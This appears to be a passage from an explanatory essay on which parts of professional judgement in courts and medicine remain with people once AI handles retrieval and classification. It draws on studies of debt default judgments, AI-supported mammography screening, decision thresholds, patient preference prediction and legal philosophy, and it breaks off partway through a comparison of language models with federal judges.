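# What human judgement remains in law and medicine when AI does the searching and classifying

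## The steps of a professional decision and which are now automated

Doctors, lawyers and judges spend much of their working time gathering information before they decide anything. A doctor looks up old test results, or a court clerk reads the exhibits attached to a claim, and then has to work out what kind of case it is and what to do about it. Software now does much of the searching and a growing share of the classifying. The rest is usually called judgement, a word that covers several different abilities.

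Automating search and classification raises the questions of which parts of judgement remain, whether a person can hand over the searching and still judge just as well, and who is responsible when a professional follows a machine's recommendation that turns out to be wrong.

### Two cases

In the first of two invented cases, a woman of 61 has a chest scan after a fall. Her ribs are intact, but the scan shows a nine-millimetre shadow on her left lung. Her doctor can take a sample with a needle (a biopsy), scan her again in three months, or leave the shadow alone.

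In the other case, a lender asks a court to order a man to pay $4,200 that he owes on a credit card, and the man does not reply. The court can then give a default judgment, a ruling for the claimant because the other side never answered. Defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Los Angeles court studied in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026). The court must still check the claim, including the date of the last payment. Under a four-year time limit, a lender that filed in February 2026 needs a last payment no earlier than February 2022. This lender gives the date as March 2022.

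Retrieval is finding the material a decision rests on. For the scan, that means earlier images of the same lung, the woman's smoking history and notes of past infections. For the debt, it means the card agreement, the sworn statement and the account records. In Los Angeles, real files for debt cases like this one run to about 55 pages.

Classification means assigning a case to a category, or giving the probability that it belongs there. In medicine, this could be labelling a shadow on a scan as malignant or benign, or giving a 15% probability that it is malignant. In law, it could be labelling a claim as in time or time-barred.

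Judgement is the part of the decision left after searching and classifying. The doctor has to decide whether a 15% chance of cancer justifies a biopsy that could collapse this patient's lung. In the debt case, according to the records, the "payment" of March 2022 was a fee the lender refunded, and the man last sent money in November 2021. Someone has to decide whether a refund counts as a payment, because if it doesn't, the lender filed three months too late.

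Action comes last. The doctor books the biopsy or the second scan, and the judge grants the order, reduces the sum or refuses. In practice people move back and forth between these steps. For example, a doctor who starts to suspect an old scar will look for older scans.

Software can contribute at any of these points, either by supplying material or by recommending a conclusion or an action. A program supplies material when it finds the woman's 2021 scan and displays it beside the new one, and makes a recommendation when it prints "probably malignant, biopsy advised".

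Both forms can appear on one screen. Worledge and colleagues built the Default Assistant, a tool for checking debt claims. For each legal requirement, the software fetches four or ten pages from the file. A language model picks out the relevant passages, and the software confirms that they occur in the documents. The model then writes a short explanation and a verdict of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied". The quoted sentence giving the date of last payment is material, and "Satisfied" is a recommendation. In the invented case, the refund could make the verdict wrong even if the quotation were accurate.

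Deference is adopting a recommendation because of its source, without working out the answer oneself. A clerk who accepts "Satisfied" without opening the cited page is deferring. If the clerk opens the page, checks the date and then ticks the same box, that is agreement rather than deference, although the two files will look identical. An override is a decision against the recommendation, as when a doctor reads "biopsy advised" and books a second scan instead.

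### Four senses of judgement

Setting payoffs means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be for the people concerned, for instance how much worse a missed cancer is than a needless biopsy. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, by the economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2019), uses the word judgement only for this step and counts classification as prediction, which machines can do.

Applying a general rule to a particular case means deciding whether the rule covers the facts when its wording doesn't settle the question. The refunded fee is an example, because the time limit runs from the last payment and the people who drafted it did not have refunds in mind.

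Professionals use contextual information, meaning relevant facts that the system was not given. The woman may mention that she had pneumonia in the spring, which can leave a scar, or the clerk may know that the building at the defendant's address burned down before the lender posted the papers.

The person who answers for a decision has to give reasons for it and face the consequences if it was wrong. A judge signs the order and a doctor's name goes on the referral, no matter how much of the work a machine did.

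Machines might do more of the weighing and the applying of rules, and someone could enter the pneumonia in the record. Responsibility for a decision is harder to transfer to a machine, because it depends on whom patients, litigants and courts can hold to account.

Residual judgement is whatever still falls to people after automation. Some tasks remain with people because machines do them worse, and others because a rule reserves them for people, however well machines do them. These two reasons are easy to confuse. A doctor who knows about a patient's pneumonia has an advantage over software that has no record of it, but only until the record is complete. A rule requires the judge's signature, so better software would not remove the need for it.

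In the debt-checking experiment by Worledge and colleagues, the tool alone was more accurate than law students working without it on all seven requirements tested. On the time limit, the tool was right in 87% of cases and the students in 78%. The design nonetheless leaves every final decision to court attorneys and judges. Keeping people involved may also improve accuracy, since students who had the tool's help did slightly better than the tool alone on six of the seven requirements. However, these differences were small and not statistically significant.

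### What machines do in late 2026

Two of California's largest courts, in Los Angeles and Riverside counties, are testing a tool from the company Learned Hand. It drafts orders and writes research memos, so it covers retrieval, classification and a first version of the judge's own text. The Los Angeles pilot began in February 2026, according to CalMatters' *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Judges have used the tool mainly in civil cases, but documents that CalMatters obtained point to possible use in criminal ones. According to KFI AM 640's *California Courts Test AI Clerk, Public Unaware of Case Use* (2026), court officials say that judges must review and edit the drafts, so that step is reserved for them by rule.

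The Default Assistant has not reached this stage; its developers and the Los Angeles court are planning a year-long study. The court is interested partly because its staff must check as many as 30,000 default judgment requests a year, and its research attorneys have about four minutes for each. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4%, the claim had a defect that should have stopped it, such as being filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the sum, and in 32%, the claimant should have corrected errors before judgment.

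The researchers then had 66 law students review cases, some with the tool and some without. Those with it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. Accuracy improved most clearly on the time limit, the balance owed and the debtor's address, which require searching many pages for particular facts. Tracing who had owned the debt takes more reasoning, and the improvements on that task could have been due to chance. This suggests that the tool helped most with retrieval. However, the students had a checklist and ten minutes per case, so the result may not apply to experienced staff who have four minutes per case.

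In medicine, the evidence is best where software flags findings in images. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have tested AI in randomised trials. The Danish Capital Region's breast screening programme and some clinics in Hungary and the United States also use AI outside trials, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026).

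European screening programmes normally have two people read each mammogram, a practice called double reading. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the Swedish MASAI trial, which compared double reading with a procedure in which a software score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to one procedure or the other. In the AI group, a commercial program gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

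The researchers let radiologists see the score from the start, reasoning that a radiologist who knows cancer is more likely in a high-scoring batch will miss fewer cancers there and raise fewer false alarms elsewhere. The software's marks on suspicious areas were hidden at first, and radiologists had instructions to turn them on only at the end of their own reading.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the trial's main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear screen and before the next one. In the table, sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening caught, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it cleared.

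| | AI-supported reading | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back for tests | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

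Radiologists in the AI group did 44% less reading and found more cancers, with no significant rise in false alarms. The difference in interval cancers could be chance. The trial showed only that the AI procedure was not worse on that measure by more than 20%, a margin the researchers had set in advance. The trial also used one program and one make of X-ray machine, in a country that already calls back few women for further tests.

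The radiologists kept the final decision and often overrode the software. It labelled 655 examinations as extra-high risk, and under the protocol, radiologists were to call these women back unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so the label amounted to a recommendation. Radiologists followed it in only 38.9% of cases and overrode it about 400 times. Had they always followed it, the number of women called back would have risen from 1,110 to roughly 1,500. Hernström and colleagues take this as showing why radiologists should have the last word, which is a fair reading. However, no group in the trial relied on the software's score without review, so the trial cannot measure how much the radiologists' last word contributed.

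A later British study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), kept the first reader's original opinion and replaced the second reader's with the output of a Google system. Several of the researchers work for Google. The study used old mammograms from 50,000 women at two London centres, together with records of what happened to the women over the following three years. No woman's care depended on it, although *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (Beger, Korchi and Agten, 2026) calls it a trial. British centres send disputed cases to arbitration, where further readers decide whether to call the woman back, and some centres do this for every proposed callback. For the study, 22 readers working in pairs carried out new arbitrations.

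The AI arrangement needed 46% fewer screen readings but produced more disagreement. Arbitrations rose from 3,449 to 5,283, so part of the human work moved from reading images to settling disputes about them. Warren and colleagues put the net saving in reading time at about 40%, assuming that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Accuracy was no worse with AI. Sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% with AI and 96.5% without. The sensitivity figures look low because the researchers also counted cancers that surfaced only later.

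The arbitrators overruled 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled it in 93 cases where the woman did have cancer, 80 of which the original screening had missed. Before arbitration, the AI arrangement had flagged 32.4% of interval cancers, against 15.4% for two human readers. Arbitration cut these figures to 8.8% and 5.9%, removing most of the early warnings.

Not all of these overrides were simply mistakes of judgement. The software had marked the wrong place in 36 of the 84 overruled cancers whose position was recorded, and a reader who looked there would have found nothing. Earlier mammograms also played a part. Arbitrators could consult them for three-quarters of the 93 women, but the software did not analyse them. Warren and colleagues think that some arbitrators dismissed the flag because they saw no change since the last image.

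Readers in a live evaluation in Aberdeen often reasoned the same way. De Vries and colleagues used a different program as an extra reader for 10,889 women. It flagged 1,345 whom the usual two readers had cleared. Human reviewers then called back 55 of these women and found 11 cancers. When reviewers dismissed a flag, in more than half the cases it was because earlier images showed no notable change. That is usually a sound reason, but the London results suggest that it sometimes leads a reader to dismiss a real cancer.

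## Deciding how much each outcome matters

A radiologist who dismisses a flag on a mammogram has to weigh a missed cancer against a needless callback. Agrawal and colleagues built their model of AI around this task of deciding how much each outcome matters.

### Prediction and payoffs

In the model, a person chooses an action x without knowing the state of the world, such as whether a shadow on a lung is cancer. Each combination of action and state has a payoff, u(x, state). A prediction is a signal that makes the person's beliefs about the state more precise. The best action is then the one with the highest average payoff, weighting each state by its probability.

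Most economists assume that the person already knows the payoffs, u. Prat (2019), in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"*, calls this assumption highly unrealistic. In Agrawal and colleagues' model, the person instead has to spend time or effort discovering the payoffs, and they call this discovery judgement.

One of their examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. If the bank knows whether the payment is honest or fraudulent, the decision is easy. If it is unsure, it also needs to know how much it would lose by refusing an honest customer or by paying a thief, and a fraud score includes neither amount.

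Their other example is a scan of a man's liver. The software reports a 66.6% chance that a mass is benign, 33.3% that it is malignant and 0.1% that it is not real. Someone still has to judge how good or bad it would be to do a biopsy, or to do nothing, in each of those three cases. The economists leave open whether that person should be the radiologist, someone later in the chain of care, or a new kind of specialist who combines radiology with pathology.

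An example with invented numbers helps show how prediction relates to judgement. A patient has a tumour that is equally likely to be slow-growing or fast-growing. Watching it is worth 6 in either case. Operating is worth 10 if surgery suits this patient for that kind of tumour, and 0 if it doesn't. Before thinking it through, the doctor sees an even chance that surgery is suitable for each kind. Operating is therefore worth 5 on average, which is less than 6, so the doctor watches.

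Now suppose that software identifies the kind of tumour perfectly. The doctor still doesn't know whether surgery suits the patient, so operating is still worth 5 on average and the prediction changes nothing. If the doctor also works out the payoff of surgery for that kind of tumour, the doctor will operate half the time (worth 10) and watch half the time (worth 6), for an average of 8. Judgement without prediction averages only 7, because the doctor can operate with confidence only if surgery would suit the patient whichever kind of tumour it was.

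Judgement also takes effort, which the model represents by reducing the payoff. If thinking reduces the payoff by a fifth, a doctor who knows the kind of tumour gets 6.4 by thinking about surgery, which is still better than 6. A doctor who doesn't know gets 5.4 at best, and would do better not to think about it. Prediction makes judgement worthwhile here because the doctor has to consider only the tumour the patient has. Economists would call the two complements, because having more of one raises the value of the other.

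In their summary, Agrawal and colleagues say that prediction and judgement are complements as long as judgement isn't too difficult. If it is, nobody attempts it and the predictions go unused. Their proof also shows that the two become substitutes when judgement is very easy, which the summary leaves out. A doctor who can readily think through both kinds of tumour in advance gains less from knowing which one it is.

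### From better prediction to automation

Once someone has worked out the best action for every state, a programmer can write those actions down and the machine can act without further help. Agrawal and colleagues explain self-driving cars this way. It is fairly easy to describe what a car should do in each situation, so the missing part was a reliable prediction of which situation the car was in.

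Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb speculate about which decisions would stay with people. In common situations, people have learned the best action and can program it. In very rare ones that software cannot tell apart, nobody knows anything better than a cautious default, which a machine can also apply. People would keep the cases in between, which software can recognise but for which nobody has decided how much each outcome matters. Better prediction adds to these cases, creating more work for human judgement. It also gives developers more human decisions to study and turn into rules, so the long-run effect could go either way. In an earlier paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they concluded that people will delegate some decisions to machines even where human input would have improved them.

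Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) have since revised their theory in *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*. They separate opportunity judgement, which is noticing that something could be improved, from payoff judgement, which is knowing what to do in a given state. Better tools always make opportunity judgement more valuable, but their effect on the value of payoff judgement depends on how people respond to them. Doctors with diagnostic software put less effort into diagnosis, and if their effort fell so far that diagnoses got worse, skill in choosing treatments would be less valuable. In the paper's medical example, diagnoses don't get worse, and the software is most useful to doctors who have the knowledge and authority to act on what it finds.

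The 2025 paper also casts more doubt on full automation. An automated system needs its judgement fixed in advance, while a person can adapt to an unusual case. As tools improve, the person using them gains more from that flexibility, so automation could become less attractive even though the technology is better. *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, a 2026 paper, fairly objects that this argument takes the machine's lack of flexibility as given, when better ways of measuring and checking results could reduce it. The conclusion does depend heavily on that assumption. If developers can keep updating a system's payoffs as easily as a person changes their mind, the advantage of keeping the person disappears.

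### The decision threshold

For a choice between two actions, the payoffs reduce to a single number. Suppose that the woman with the shadow on her lung has cancer with probability p. If she doesn't have cancer, a biopsy is a mistake (a false positive), and cFP measures how much worse it is than leaving the shadow alone. If she does have cancer, leaving the shadow alone is a mistake (a false negative), and cFN measures how much worse it is than a biopsy.

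The average cost of a biopsy is (1 − p) × cFP, and the average cost of leaving the shadow alone is p × cFN. The biopsy is therefore the better choice when

p × cFN > (1 − p) × cFP

Collecting the terms in p gives p > cFP / (cFP + cFN). The right-hand side is the decision threshold:

p* = cFP / (cFP + cFN)

The risk threshold for a biopsy depends only on how many times worse a missed cancer would be than a needless biopsy. Suppose two patients each have an 8% risk of cancer. For the first, a missed cancer would be 19 times as bad, so her threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 5%, and she should have the biopsy. The second has severe emphysema, which makes a collapsed lung from the biopsy more dangerous. A missed cancer would be only 9 times as bad for him, so his threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, and he should not have it. Perfectly accurate software would estimate the same 8% risk for both patients,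 so its estimates alone would give no reason to treat them differently.

The threshold also depends on the alternatives. If the patient can have another scan in three months, a wrong decision to wait delays the diagnosis but doesn't prevent it. That lowers cFN and raises the threshold.

Developers can train a program to treat missed cancers as worse than false alarms, or train it only to estimate probabilities and let users decide afterwards how bad each error is. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, argues that the second approach is usually better. Building preferences into training can push the scores of different cases closer together, and if a 4% risk and a 12% risk end up with nearly the same score, no later adjustment can separate them. A plain probability is also useful to both of the patients above, whereas a program that prints only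 "biopsy advised" has already applied somebody's threshold.

Gans makes an exception for users who find it hard to work out or apply the right threshold, because they may do better if the software does it. That exception could cover a lot of ordinary practice, since few doctors or patients have ever put a number on how much worse one error is than another. People also disagree about whether even a bare probability is free of value choices.

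### Standards of proof

Courts use thresholds too, although they rarely express them as percentages. In most civil cases the claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. That is a threshold of 50%, which the formula gives when the two errors are equally bad. Using it in the debt case means treating an order that the man pay $4,200 he doesn't owe as exactly as bad as denying the lender $4,200 he does owe. The money probably matters more to him than to the lender, but the civil standard doesn't account for that.

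Criminal courts require much stronger proof. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If his ten means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10 / (10 + 1), or about 91%. A court using this threshold would not necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicted, because that ratio also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how strong the evidence tends to be.

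Legislatures and earlier courts set these standards, so the weight of each outcome is settled before a judge hears any evidence. Medical committees do much the same in clinical guidelines. Suppose a committee recommends repeat scans below a 10% risk of cancer and a biopsy above it. Whether or not its members thought of it that way, they have judged that delaying a biopsy for a patient with cancer is nine times as bad as doing one on a patient without it. The US federal sentencing guidelines also set values in advance, giving a range of months in prison for each combination of offence level and criminal history.

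Software can apply rules like these without asking anyone how bad each outcome is. This is good evidence that a professional need not supply the payoffs in every case, but weaker evidence that people need not supply them at all, since people wrote the rules. A fixed ratio suits some patients and defendants badly. A 10% cut-off suits the man with emphysema, but the woman whose threshold is 5% would miss a biopsy she ought to have. US judges can depart from the sentencing ranges for similar reasons.

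### Predicting what a patient wants

Systems that try to learn payoffs from the people concerned pose a stronger challenge. In 2019 Agrawal and colleagues thought AI could infer what people value only through simple experiments in closed settings. Prat agreed that judgement was a different kind of problem, which more data would not solve. A university can train software on past admissions to predict applicants' grades, but the software can't learn from those grades which students will do most for the university's reputation and finances decades later.

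Goldfarb now accepts that software can in principle learn to predict judgement if it has enough data. He said so in a podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, and attributed the idea to Prat, although Prat's published comment supports the opposite view. Goldfarb added that there may never be enough data, that tastes change, and that nobody observes what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

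Medicine offers the most direct tests, because doctors often treat people who cannot say what they want. A relative then usually decides, and in many countries must choose what the patient would have chosen, a principle called substituted judgement. In 2014 the ethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" to help. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, attitudes and treatment wishes. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want.

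*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used machine learning on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in a medical record, and a third added details of personal preferences. All three predicted people's wishes more accurately than their partners did, but the best was right only 70.6% of the time.

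How impressive this is depends on how accurate relatives are, and published accounts differ. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes relatives as no more reliable than chance. But the Swiss researchers say their models did as well as or better than typical published estimates for relatives, which implies that some of those estimates are close to 70%. The case for using a predictor is much weaker if relatives are already that accurate.

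Other researchers have tried to predict an individual's wishes from that person's own earlier choices. Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Predict Patient's Preferences*, reported a 2025 test in which GPT-4 chose between cancer treatments for 50 simulated patients. The treatments differed in survival, side effects on daily health and cost. GPT-4 was about 70% accurate. The simulated patients were based on real people's answers, but real patients may be less consistent.

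How well AI predicts a person's choices seems to depend a good deal on the method. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) gave language models 20 examples of how a person would allocate kidneys between patients and asked them to predict that person's other choices. The examples barely improved their predictions. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 examples was right about 82% of the time, or 76% when people could also answer that they were undecided. The examples therefore contained information about each person's values that the language models did not use.

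More ambitious proposals would train a language model on a patient's own messages, records and other writing. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes an early prototype that applies a person's priorities to new medical situations and shows which values led to each suggestion. The prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time.

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that if a patient's writing contains real evidence of their wishes, the family can read it themselves, in context, and if it doesn't, such a system will produce a plausible answer that reflects what people in general want. The argument is persuasive when the evidence is a single clear email. But someone's messages may run to many thousands of pages, and a family at a hospital bedside can't read them all. Software could still help by finding the relevant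 passages and leaving the family to weigh them.

These systems were still experimental in late 2025. In *Should an AI copy of you help decide*, Belanger (2025) asked researchers in the field and found that no hospital was using one yet.

### Asking the patient

Most patients can speak for themselves, and a doctor could enter their wishes into the system. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether this works by giving four language models two cases based on US care workers' notes, one involving chemotherapy and the other chest discomfort. Added to each case was a statement of the patient's wishes, such as preferring quality of life over length of life, or a note that the patient had expressed no preference. The models recommended a course of action and rated how aggressive it was from 1 to 5.

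When no patient preference was stated, GPT-5.2's ratings averaged 3.5, while those of Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro both averaged 2.0. When Basu added the patient's wishes, the ratings changed by an average of 13% to 27% of the largest possible change, depending on the model. DeepSeek-R1's ratings moved in the direction of the patient's wishes in every applicable case, but Gemini 3 Pro's did so in only 62.5%. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time, so a doctor who read only the explanation could easily think the wishes had counted for more than they did.

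The study is small. Basu ran each combination once, the models rated their own recommendations, and newer models have since replaced them. No panel of doctors established how far the recommendations should have moved, and some patients' wishes should leave a treatment plan unchanged. The differences in starting point are harder to attribute to these limitations. Those differences mean a hospital's choice of product can affect how aggressively it treats patients who express no view.

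*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) found a different kind of default. Language models given ethical dilemmas about rare diseases tended to put equal distribution of resources ahead of benefit to the patient. The researchers have not yet compared this ranking with the views of clinicians and families, so it may or may not be a fault. Either way, it is a judgement about how much each outcome matters, and no one treating the patient made it. In the same interview, Goldfarb warns organisations that choosing an AI vendor means delegating to it part of the decision about what matters.

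### Limits of learning from past choices

A system that learns from people's choices will also learn their mistakes. The economists Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues point out that choices differ partly because people want different things and partly because they make errors. A choice alone does not show whether it reflects a preference or an error. A patient who refused a biopsy may have cared little about a small risk, or may have misunderstood the leaflet.

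Medical records also reflect how hospitals have treated people. In the United States, Black and Hispanic patients are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) attributes the gap both to cultural differences in what people want and to historically rooted mistrust of medicine. Software trained on these records would predict the same gap for future patients. Its predictions would be wrong to the extent that the gap reflects patients' fear that doctors will give up on them too soon, rather than their wishes.

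*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that were hard to foresee. Relatives also struggle to predict these changes, so the difficulty gives no special reason to prefer a human guess.

A more basic problem is that the patient may have no settled preference to find. The woman with the shadow on her lung has probably never compared a collapsed lung with a late diagnosis. She forms a view while her doctor explains the two, and the explanation influences it. Basu quotes a warning by the ethicists Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models could interfere with this process by subtly steering patients towards certain values. Doctors can steer patients too, and a patient may find it easier to question a program at length than a busy consultant. Ludwig and colleagues see a use for AI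 as a thought partner that helps people reach the choice they would make after carefully considering all the information. Such a system would help form the preference it was supposed to discover, so its accuracy would be hard to define, let alone test.

Even an accurate prediction would not settle what to do. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have chosen and a moral claim that this choice should decide the matter. More data can improve the answer to the factual question, but someone with the standing to do so must still decide whose values should govern. The woman with the shadow on her lung can still speak for herself, so she is the one to make that decision.

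## Applying a general rule to a particular case

Once people have decided how much each outcome matters, they often write a rule, such as a 10% cut-off for biopsies or a four-year limit on suing for a debt. Someone then has to decide whether a particular case falls under the rule. The German philosopher Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that rules alone could never settle this.

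### Kant's regress

The argument has five steps:

1. A rule is general. It describes a kind of case and doesn't mention the particular one at hand.
2. Applying the rule therefore means recognising that this case is of that kind.
3. Suppose that a person could do this only by following a second rule, which sets out when the first one applies.
4. The second rule is general too, so applying it would take a third rule, and so on without end.
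5. Nobody can work through an endless series of rules, yet people do apply rules.

At some point, a person must apply a rule without following a further rule about how to apply it. Kant called this ability judgement and concluded that it cannot consist entirely of rules.

The debt case shows how the regress starts. The court could decide whether the refunded fee was a payment by adopting a second rule, that money counts as a payment only if the lender keeps it. That rule would settle this case. But another lender might set the money against a later charge instead of returning it, and the court would have to decide whether that lender had kept it. Each new rule leaves fewer doubtful cases, but someone still has to recognise which cases it covers.

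Kant thought that people could practise judgement but not learn it as a set of instructions. He wrote that a doctor or a judge may know many excellent rules and still misapply them because they lack natural ability or training on examples and real cases.

Kant's argument is convincing about rules that a person has to understand and consult, but it doesn't show that only people can apply rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, programmers built expert systems by asking professionals to state the rules they followed. *The Paradox of Professional Input* (Ganuthula and Balaraman, 2025) describes how professionals struggled to put much of their skill into words, and how the systems worked only in narrow fields. This is consistent with Kant's argument. A machine learning system instead learns from examples, such as scans that radiologists have already labelled, so nobody has to state a rule for telling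 one kind of scan from another.

The computer still follows instructions to multiply and add numbers, but a processor carries them out without interpreting them, so the regress never begins. Something similar is presumably true of nerve cells. The argument does not show whether a person or machine that applies a rule in this way gets the right answer.

### Open texture

In 1958 the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but may or may not cover a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. Hart called the clear cases the core of the rule's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra.

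In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart used the term "open texture" for the uncertainty of general words in borderline cases, and argued that better drafting could not remove it. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they haven't decided what they want in an unforeseen case until it arises. A council that bans vehicles from a park may want peace there without ever having weighed it against the pleasure of children in electric toy cars. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024) points out that the difficulty is worse when a rule uses an abstract word such as "justice" or "bias".

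The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller had already replied to the park example in 1958. He imagined local patriots who wanted to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any ordinary definition, yet few people would think that the council meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that people must consider a rule's purpose as well as the meaning of its words to identify even the clear cases. With an ordinary car, the rule's purpose is so obvious that they don't notice they are considering it.

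A defender of Hart can answer that the memorial belongs in the penumbra of doubtful cases. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on training legal AI, puts a memorial tank there. But this answer concedes much of Fuller's point if the rule's purpose helps to determine which cases are doubtful.

Legal philosophers also disagree about what a judge does in a doubtful case. Hart thought the law did not settle such a case, so the judge had to choose. Ronald Dworkin thought the judge should look for the interpretation that best justifies the community's legal practice, so the judge's answer can still be right or wrong. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) explains that Cass Sunstein gives earlier decisions more weight than the general rule.

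### When classification is the legal question

In a contested case, classifying the facts often decides the legal question. Once someone has decided that a refunded fee is not a payment, for example, the lender's claim is out of time. When software labels a shadow on a lung malignant, a laboratory can later check the label against a tissue sample. There is no such test for whether a refund is a payment, so a court that adopts the software's answer leaves the legal decision to the software. Automating classification therefore automates the judgement in contested cases, but it takes away little judgement in clear ones, which *Closing the Loop* argues make up a meaningful portion of the law.

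Some judges and scholars hope that asking a language model what a legal text means will make rulings more objective. Coan and Surden (2025) trace the wish to remove human subjectivity from judging back at least to Jeremy Bentham, who died in 1832. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, call the promise false. One reason to agree is that models interpret the same rules differently. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had five models judge whether chatbot responses complied with 56 written rules, and their judgements differed on a significant number of the rules. Most models leaned towards broad interpretations, but they interpreted a ban on offending non-western cultures narrowly. A court that chose one of these models would therefore also be choosing an approach to interpretation.

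In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) tested the disagreement between Hart and Fuller directly. They gave 115 people and four language models short stories about rules, including one that banned vehicles from a park. In another story, a restaurant bans dogs to stop noisy pets disturbing its customers. A blind man who brings a well-trained guide dog breaks the rule's wording but not its purpose, and a customer who brings a badly behaved monkey does the opposite.

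A rule's wording and purpose both affected whether people and models thought that someone had broken it. The models might have memorised published versions of the stories, so the researchers also wrote new ones that were not online when the models were trained. People gave the wording slightly less weight in the new stories, which nobody had predicted, and all four models also gave it less weight.

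This is good evidence that the models had learned something general about applying rules. In a further experiment, letting models reason for longer made no detectable difference to most of their answers, although two models shifted towards the rule's purpose. Their ability therefore doesn't seem to depend on working through explicit steps, which fits Kant's argument. The models' answers varied less than people's, though, and those of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus had about half the human spread.

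### Framing a clinical problem

Doctors also have to fit cases to categories, but first they have to decide what the problem is. Suppose a 74-year-old man tells his doctor he keeps falling. The cause could be his heart, his blood pressure tablets, his eyesight or a badly lit staircase, and each way of framing the problem leads to different tests and software. A program that reads heart tracings may be excellent at detecting an irregular rhythm, but it can't check the lighting on the stairs. A language model can suggest other ways to frame the problem, and may well suggest one the doctor missed, but the doctor still has to decide which to pursue first.

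A doctor must next decide whether a diagnostic label fits the patient. The American Psychiatric Association's manual, DSM-5, lists nine symptoms of major depression. A patient must have at least five during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest, and they must cause significant distress or interfere with daily life. Software can easily count symptoms, but suppose a woman clearly has four and has also slept badly for years because she works night shifts. Deciding whether her poor sleep counts as a fifth symptom is much like deciding whether a refund counts as a payment.

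Adding rules has not removed the difficulty of applying them to particular patients in psychiatry. Before 2013, the field's diagnostic manual, the DSM, generally ruled out a diagnosis of depression if the symptoms followed a bereavement and had lasted less than two months. The fifth edition dropped that exclusion and left clinicians to judge whether a grieving patient was also depressed.

A doctor can also ask whether the label would help. A diagnosis of depression might give the woman access to therapy and sick pay. It might also lead to drugs she doesn't need, or distract everyone from her working hours. Her doctor could reasonably offer support without deciding that she meets the criteria. Accurately predicting which label most psychiatrists would choose, as software might, doesn't establish whether the label would help her, because that depends on its consequences and how much each one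 matters to her.

### Language models and federal judges

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran have compared language models with judges on identical cases. In their first comparison, *Judge AI* (2026), they repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run on 31 US federal judges. The judges heard a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case. A lower court had convicted a general of aiding and abetting for supplying an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

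Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent (an earlier decision on the same point) and the defendant. Some judges received a precedent that did not require such proof, so the conviction should stand. The others received one that did, which pointed to reversal. The defendant was either a Croat who regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The experimenters considered this difference legally irrelevant.

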